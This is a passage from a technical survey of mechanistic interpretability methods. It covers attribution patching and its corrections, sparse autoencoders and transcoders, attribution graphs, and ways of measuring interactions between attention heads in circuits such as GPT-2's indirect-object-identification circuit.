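| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia 410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The gains were large on IOI in most models and small on factual recall, where even the five-step version left errors of 32% to 64%. On IOI with Pythia 410M, the single correction more than doubled the error, as in the long patch above.

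Correcting the estimates can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect on the IOI task. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. With this correction, the 20 highest-ranked heads were the same as under patching, while attribution patching alone found 19 of them.

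Zhang and Wang's results suggest that most of the error for MLP neurons comes from the neurons' own activation functions. On Pythia 410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons just before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them just after it. The true effect is the same in both cases, because the rest of the network receives the same value. However, Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from non-linear functions downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own non-linearity. For attention heads this is true by construction, because they patch each head just before a linear transformation.

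They also report that a correction based on a neuron's own curvature had an error of more than 750%. But their formula leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the score, so this result is weak evidence of how well a proper local correction would work.

### Moving one head or all heads

Zhang and Wang distinguish two ways of applying integrated gradients to heads. We can move one head from its original to its altered value while the other heads keep their original values, and average the slope along the way. With enough steps, this gives the head's exact patching effect. We can also move all heads together, as EAP-IG does, so that the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads.

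The two calculations measure different things. The table uses smooth versions of AND and OR, with A and B both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the altered run. Each entry is a drop in the output.

| Output | Patch A alone | Attribution patching for A | Average slope, A moves alone | Average slope, A and B move together | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
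| A + B − AB (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Local linearity holds exactly in both rows because each output is linear in A when B is fixed, so attribution patching is exact for A alone. But its scores for A and B sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the joint effect is 1 for both. When A and B move together, A's slope changes as B changes. Each component then receives half of the interaction, so the scores add up to the joint effect.

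EAP-IG's scores don't predict the effect of patching one head, and they don't distinguish AND from OR. But they do reveal redundant components, which both EAP and patching one head at a time miss. This may partly explain why EAP-IG finds faithful circuits.

The same issue affects the second-order correction. To save time, Zhang and Wang calculate one Hessian product for all heads together and read off each head's share. If δᵢ is the change in head i and Hᵢⱼ is the block of second derivatives for heads i and j, that share is

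½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first part is the correction for head i alone, and the sum contains its interactions with all the other heads. For AND and OR, this changes A's score to 1/2, the same as when both heads move together. The guarantees for the correction apply only to the first part.

The interactions can be much larger than the correction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two on the IOI task in Qwen3-8B. The combined size of a head's interaction terms was typically 5.8 times its own curvature with 32 heads included, and 77 times with all 1,152.

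Separate calculations avoid the interactions but remove most of the speed advantage. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons separately reduced the total error on the IOI task from 1.47% to 1.32% of the total effect. The four-step version took 132 seconds per layer and barely improved on the 1.32% error. Patching every neuron in the layer took 125 seconds and had no approximation error.

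### Learning from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues therefore spend their computing time on patching a few components and use the results to correct the other estimates. For a single text, they do the following:

1. Calculate attribution scores for all neurons in a layer.
2. Patch 64 neurons, chosen evenly from the smallest to the largest scores, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron they don't patch.
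4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores and use the exact results for them.

This method works when the errors on a text tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest scores.

The method can also estimate each head's typical error on one set of texts and use it to correct the head's average effect on others. On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the heads and texts chosen for measurement were unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

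### Token positions

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that an edge's EAP score is usually a sum over all the token positions in a text. Summing assumes that position doesn't matter. If an edge scores +2 at a repeated name and −2 at the last word, its total is zero and EAP drops it. If the edge matters only at the repeated name, EAP may keep it, but the circuit then includes it at every position.

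Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, drop this assumption and score edges separately at different positions. This is easy when all examples have the same length, because the fifth token always plays the same role. When lengths differ, the scores for a position would mix unrelated words. They solve this with a schema that divides each example into spans whose meanings are similar across examples. For the IOI sentences, the spans could be the first name, the second name, the repeated name and the words in between. The method then combines the scores for each span across examples, wherever the span occurs.

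Haklay and colleagues report that the resulting circuits offer a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods. The schema adds the assumption that all the tokens in a span play the same role. The method still relies on EAP's slopes, so separating the positions does not address saturation. It also still needs an altered sentence that lines up with the original, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes is a requirement of both EAP and EAP-IG.

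### Splitting activations into two parts

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), to avoid ACDC's many patching runs. CD-T calculates how much one model component contributes to another by splitting every activation into a relevant part β, which comes from the component under study, and an irrelevant part γ, which is everything else.

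A linear transformation W keeps the parts separate, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. A non-linear function f generally leaves a cross-term:

f(β + γ) − f(β) − f(γ).

This is the interaction between the two parts, which Chen and colleagues put into a separate compensation term in Skill Path. A method with only two parts has to assign it to one of them or divide it. In the ReLU example from that discussion, β = 3, γ = −1 and the cross-term is −1. Each of the following rules gives parts that sum to the output of 2:

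| Where the cross-term goes | Relevant part | Irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant part | 3 | −1 |
| Relevant part | 2 | 0 |
| Half to each | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If the cross-term is assigned to the irrelevant part, the relevant part is what the component would produce on its own. If it is assigned to the relevant part, the relevant part is what the output would lose without the component. Splitting the cross-term equally gives the Shapley value for two players.

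Attention creates cross-terms even without a softmax, because a head multiplies attention weights by values. If both have a relevant and an irrelevant part, two of the four terms in their product mix relevant with irrelevant. The rule for dividing these mixed terms between the two parts affects how the input to every later layer is split, and new cross-terms arise there. The parts still add up exactly to the true activation, but a component's contribution can depend on the rule as well as on the network.

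## Graphs of learned features

Most methods so far score components built into the architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks. A path through these components can have an accurate score and still be hard to interpret, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both French text and dates, we can't tell from a strong path through it which of the two mattered.

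One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features can fit in a plane if their directions are 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, with a value of 1, a measurement along the first direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU would turn this −0.5 into 0, but such errors are harder to remove when many features are active at once.

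### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these features. It learns a large set of directions vᵢ and writes an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, b is a constant vector and ε is the error. Training penalises both the error and the feature activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then work out what a feature represents, mostly from the texts that activate it.

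A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the input activates the feature, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. These features replace the MLP neurons, where Elhage and colleagues had to stop their path expansion.

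Neither method guarantees that the features it finds are ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the scoring methods of the previous section to SAE features:

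1. Use SAEs to split the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream into features, and keep each error ε as a component of its own.
2. Estimate how much each component affects the score when its activation changes to its value on an altered sentence. Keep those whose average effect exceeds a threshold.
3. Estimate the effect of each edge between the remaining components in a similar way, and apply a second threshold.

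Attribution patching worked well for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two activations. Features from the same block can change together across these points, so their scores can include interactions between them, as in EAP-IG.

Sparse Feature Circuits tested its method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B. It measured faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value, on a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the full model). It left out the first third of the circuit, because early components tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. About 100 components accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. When the circuits were built from neurons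 instead, accounting for half of the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

This comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error term counts as one component even though it is a whole vector. Performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, and fell less when they removed only those for the attention and MLP outputs.

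One circuit handles sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girl", not "teacher". Pythia and Gemma both use two pathways. In one, features that detect the number of the main subject directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help move this information to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. The circuit has 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, few enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness is only 0.21 in each model, so the two pathways describe only part of how the models choose the verb.

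### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build graphs from transcoder features instead. They worked at Anthropic and studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each receive input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

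aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ) and ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l.

The rows of Eₗ are encoder vectors and the columns of Dₖₗ are decoder vectors. A JumpReLU returns its input above a learned threshold and zero below it.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction and call the result a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.

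To study one prompt, they make the match exact:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales. Hold both fixed.
2. Replace each MLP block with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is a constant vector equal to whatever the prediction missed.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens.
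4. Calculate the edges and prune the graph.

The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s. The weight wₛₜ is the sum over all routes from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through attention heads and the residual stream but not through other features. One edge in the graph is therefore already a pathway through the original model.

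For example, in a two-dimensional residual stream, suppose feature s has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0), and feature t has encoder vector (1, 1). The direct route through the residual stream has weight (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1. An attention head with attention weight 0.5 also carries the signal and maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), so this route has weight 0.5 × (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 0.5. With a normalisation scale of 1, the edge from s to t has weight 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3.

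Suppose an error term adds −1 to the input of t, and the threshold of t is zero. The input is then 3 − 1 = 2, and the activation is also 2. If the weight from t to an output logit is 3, the edge between them is 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose s also has a direct edge of 2 to the logit, bringing the logit to 8. The two-step path from s through t contributes 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9.

| Path | Contribution | Influence |
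|---|---|---|
| s → t → logit | 9 | 9/16 |
| error → t → logit | −3 | 3/16 |
| s → logit | 2 | 4/16 |
| Sum | 8 | 1 |

Ameisen and colleagues prune by influence, shown in the last column. They divide each edge's absolute value by the total of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. The two edges into t become 3/4 and 1/4, and the edges into the logit become 6/8 and 2/8. A path's influence is the product of these fractions. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. Because influence ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other still count as important.

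### What adds up by construction

On the chosen prompt, the incoming edges of each feature sum exactly to its input, and the model with error terms gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is little evidence of the transcoder's quality, because the error terms correct any mistake it makes, as the compensation terms do in Skill Path. Even a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would match exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

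The contributions also don't measure the effect of removing a feature. In the example, the two paths from s contribute 11 in total. But without s, the input of t is −1, so t switches off and the logit falls by only 8. It would fall by 11 only if t stayed on, which is the fixed-gate assumption again. The error terms are also constants with no incoming edges, although in the original model, removing a feature would also change the missing part of an MLP output that they represent.

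Cross-layer features make the graphs simpler but can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from transcoders trained on one layer each has a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph combines these into features at layer 1. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

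### What the graph leaves out

The largest omission is how attention patterns form. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't explain why the model attends to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B and the tokens after it, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

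The graph also includes only active features, so it omits features whose inactivity matters. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found in a study of hallucination that features for known people suppress "can't answer" features, which then don't appear in the graph. Error terms can hide even more. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source.

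Each graph describes only one prompt. Multiplying decoder and encoder vectors gives weights that apply to every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by restricting the analysis to features involved in two-digit addition.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of the attention patterns. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual stream at the attending position and at the attended position. If we use SAEs to write both as sums of features, the score becomes

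Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ vᵢᵀ W vⱼ + terms with constants and errors,

where i runs over features at the attending position, j runs over features at the attended position, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Each term involves a pair of features and disappears if either one is missing, like an AND. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such terms.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to tokens with features for names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. Other heads had moved information to the "Sally" token that the previous word was "Aunt". When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the calculation of these attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

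This intervention also shows how much a fixed attention pattern can hide. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many changes had the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention patterns aren't frozen, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on the tokens for B and adding it to those for another option changed the model's answer.

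The pair terms add up to the attention score but not to the attention weight, because the softmax normalizes scores across positions. With two positions, a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997 if the other score is 0, but only 0.5 if the other score is also 8. The method has no automatic way to find which competing positions mattered. Kamath and colleagues also replace the transcoders with SAEs at every layer so that each edge passes through at most one head, but this makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear.

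Other researchers have looked for smaller sets of directions that explain attention. Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among a few interpretable components and measures how much of each score those components leave unexplained.

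### Tests in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model and may not predict how the original model behaves. Ameisen and colleagues test whether it does by changing features in the original. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one pathway calculates the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the pathways are largely separate.

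Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on later features. This figure may overstate how well the graphs predict longer paths. The researchers point out that direct edges are almost certain to hold because they also froze attention patterns in these experiments. Only the effects that pass through further features are a real test.

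A broader test made the same change to the original model and to the replacement model with its error terms, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The case studies were less demanding tests, because they usually changed groups of features, used the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values rather than setting them to zero.

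Two later works explain why such tests need the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, notes that an experiment inside the replacement model will agree with the graph by definition. It therefore ablates single features in the unmodified generator and checks whether other features change as the graph predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave identically in the tests. It gives more weight to an intervention on the original model, which answered "Sacramento" when a Texas feature was replaced with a California one. A misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't occur in such experiments.

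Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers.

They then compared the slopes of each transcoder with those of the MLP block it replaces. Attribution graphs depend on these slopes, which determine how a small change should pass along a path through a feature. In Gemma 3 4B, the model they examined most closely, the neuron features accounted for most of the agreement, and the other features matched the block poorly. In late layers, the block's own most active neurons matched its slopes at least as well as the full transcoder did.

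Shabalin and Piotrowski also claim that only neuron features recur when they retrain a transcoder from a different random start. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in transcoders with about 32,000 features, but 48% in those with a million.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results partly conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. But after they trained a linear correction to the output, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. They trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, which may explain some of this advantage.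 Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none.

### Choosing features with few connections

SAEs and transcoders are trained to find features that are rarely active, which doesn't ensure that few edges connect them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) instead aims for features with few connections. "Interaction" in the title means an edge between features in adjacent layers, not a joint effect.

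Suppose a layer has activations x₁ and x₂, and the next layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and 2(x₁ − x₂). Each output depends on both activations, so the graph has four edges. If we use the sum and the difference as features instead, each output depends on only one of them, so the graph needs only two edges.

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) finds such features in two steps:

1. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
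2. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, collect the slopes of the next layer's features over many inputs. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that line up best with these slopes, and drop those that have no effect on the next layer.

The slopes vary between inputs, but the method must use the same directions for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't proved that their choice of directions gives the fewest edges. They measure the strength of each edge with integrated gradients and test the graph by removing the weakest edges until performance drops.

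LIB worked best on small image classifiers. It needed fewer edges than PCA alone in every layer of all five networks, and one network kept almost all of its accuracy with 25 edges between each pair of layers. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions.

Results were mixed for five small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In the middle layer, LIB left about 3 irrelevant features across all five models, compared with about 14 for PCA. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention block in all five models, but across the MLP block in only three. Its features were no easier to interpret overall.

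In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges with either method before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. LIB did slightly better in some layers. The first four features tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and the graph had no recognisable modules. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because it cannot find more features than there are dimensions, while language models may represent many more.

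## Measuring how components interact

Three heads in the IOI circuit, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues disabled all three by replacing their outputs with averages from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on it. Other heads partly made up for the loss, and the negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit, lowered it less. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups because each directly changed the logit difference by more than 2% once the name movers were disabled. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this cutoff was arbitrary and that only four of the eight behave like name movers.

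Later layers can also compensate for a whole missing layer. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated attention layers one at a time in a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual sentences. The answer's logit usually fell by less than the ablated layer had directly contributed to it. Later attention layers contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

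### The gap between noising and denoising

A component's noising and denoising effects differ by its interaction with whatever bypasses it, so patching in both directions is enough to measure that interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences paired with three-name sentences. The table shows some of the results, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

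| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
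| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe three patterns. Name movers and the backups that behave like them have negative interactions because each adds less when the rest of the model is already processing the original sentence. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from that name. These heads all have positive interactions and little or no denoising effect. The two negative name movers do harm in both runs, but slightly less in the original run. Most of the other heads have interactions close to zero.

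Restoring the heads that detect repetition does so little partly because the altered sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", the two names the score compares. Restoring one of these heads may redirect the name movers, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's own output adds "Mary" directly.

The four backups that behave like name movers rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by denoising, and 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by noising. The top 26 heads by noising, as many as the known circuit contains, include all but one of these backups. They also leave out head 9.6, a name mover, because removing it from the intact model raises the logit difference. Denoising misses more of the circuit. All nine heads that detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is by denoising.

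Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in a head's output between the two sentences, and let δ_B be the change in everything that bypasses it. Let H̄ be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs being compared. The interaction is then

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

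The interaction can't be larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in that region. Both changes are small when the original and altered sentences are similar, so noising and denoising should agree better. The rank correlation between the two was 0.989 for subject-verb agreement, where the altered sentence changes one word from singular to plural. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different names. But the higher correlation doesn't make swapping names a better test. With swapped names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with three different names.

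### Interactions between pairs of heads

A head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify which other heads are involved. To identify them, Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised two heads or groups of heads together and subtracted their separate effects from the joint effect. The result equals the change in one head's noising effect when the other is already noised. Because this experiment removes components instead of restoring them, redundant pairs have positive interactions, as in the OR example.

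The results don't match the label "backup" well. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 behave like name movers and have negative interactions in the single-head test, but removing the three name movers changed each one's effect by less than 0.02. Their negative interactions therefore probably involve other parts of the model. The effect of head 10.2, which promotes both names, changed much more, rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24).

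The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name. The strongest was −0.50, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. We would expect this if the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal from the heads that detect the repeated name, since removing either head in a pair blocks some of the same signal.

The S-inhibition heads had positive interactions with both negative name movers. Removing one S-inhibition head, 8.6, halved the harm each negative name mover did. A positive interaction can therefore mean that two helpful heads are redundant, or that one head's harm depends on the other.

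MLP blocks can also be partly redundant. When GPT-2 small completes a range of years, removing MLP block 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing block 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The researchers who found this circuit described the early MLP blocks as a chain in which each block relies on the earlier ones, except that block 2 doesn't rely on block 1. A pure chain would produce negative interactions, meaning that removing two blocks lowers the score by less than the sum, as happens with blocks 0 and 1 (−0.286).

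### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number for each pair mixes up different kinds of cooperation. They replace a set of components with background values and restore them in every combination. A component's gain is the improvement that comes from restoring it in a particular context. They divide its largest gain into three parts:

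- The unique part is its smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part is its gain when restored alone, minus its smallest gain.
- The synergistic part is its largest gain, minus its gain when restored alone.

Here is the result for component A in the three cases from the start:

| Output | Gain alone | Gain with B restored | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
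| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Their main theoretical example is a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Replacing any input with a random bit makes the output equally likely to be right or wrong, with an average squared error of 1/2. Restoring an input therefore reduces the error only if the other two are already in place, so the entire gain of 1/2 is synergistic. Some pair scores based on the Shapley value are zero for every pair here, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers this example, not every possible function. Their own three-part profile detects the synergy but doesn't identify which other inputs a component needs.

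They calculate the interaction between two components under restoring in every context. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative value. A pair has both if its interaction is positive in some contexts and negative in others.

They applied this to ten heads from the IOI circuit, replacing heads' activations with their averages. Each head can be replaced or kept, which gives 1,024 combinations. The ten heads form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 contexts, one for each combination of the other eight heads. The table shows the averages they report for pairs of roles.

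| Pair of roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The strongest synergy, between induction and S-inhibition heads, is an average over four pairs, while the strongest redundancy comes from a single pair, heads 3.0 and 5.5. In one summary, Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy for both roles.

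The synergy between S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found by removing heads. The size of each interaction is harder to interpret because it is the most extreme value from 256 contexts, so one unusual context in which several other heads are missing can give a pair a high score.

Aghilar and colleagues also say that patching one head at a time nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. But their first-order score measures a head's gain when the other nine are missing, whereas the usual test removes one head from an intact model. In the noising experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, these heads ranked 12th, 10th and 7th out of 144.

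Head 9.6 has a unique part of −1.21, which Aghilar and colleagues interpret as backup behaviour. Redundancy alone would give a smallest gain of zero, as in the OR example. The negative value means restoring the head makes the answer worse in at least one context, which fits the head's negative noising effect.

### Interactions averaged over a dataset

All of these measurements depend on the replacement values we choose. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris instead define interactions relative to a whole dataset. They write a function's value on one input as the sum of its average over the dataset, the effect of each part of the input, and the interactions between parts.

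Take f = xy. Let μₓ and μᵧ be the averages of x and y, and let Cov = E[xy] − μₓμᵧ be their covariance, where E means the average over the dataset. The terms are:

- the average output, E[xy] = μₓμᵧ + Cov
- the effect of x at the average y, (x − μₓ)μᵧ
- the effect of y at the average x, (y − μᵧ)μₓ
- the interaction, (x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ) − Cov

These terms add up to xy. The interaction term, called a Wick product, measures how much x and y deviate together from their averages, compared with how much they usually do. The same definition works for other functions and for more than two inputs.

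For example, suppose x and y are each 0 or 2 with equal probability and have the same value 75% of the time. Both averages are 1 and E[xy] is 1.5, so the covariance is 0.5.

| x, y | Probability | Average output | Effect of x | Effect of y | Interaction | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2, 0 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
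| 0, 0 | 3/8 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction column averages to zero over the dataset, as it does for any values of x and y. To measure the average interaction, MacLeod and colleagues therefore use a different quantity, the generalised cumulant:

K = E[f(x, y)] − EₓEᵧ[f(x, y)].

The left-hand average is over pairs of x and y that occur together in the data, while the right-hand average is over x and y drawn separately. For f = xy, K is the covariance, E[xy] − μₓμᵧ. In the example it is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

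Independent resampling removes this interaction. If we draw x and y from different inputs, as causal scrubbing may do with two components, the average output falls from 1.5 to 1, a drop equal to the original K. In the resampled data, the two averages in the formula are equal, so K is zero.

K is also zero whenever f is additive or whenever x and y are statistically independent. Independent inputs can still interact when we patch them, so a value of zero doesn't show that we can score the components separately.

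MacLeod and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues measured roughly this quantity when they tested the backup heads, and that it was large. Here x is the inputs to the name movers and y is the inputs to the backups.

### Interactions between edges

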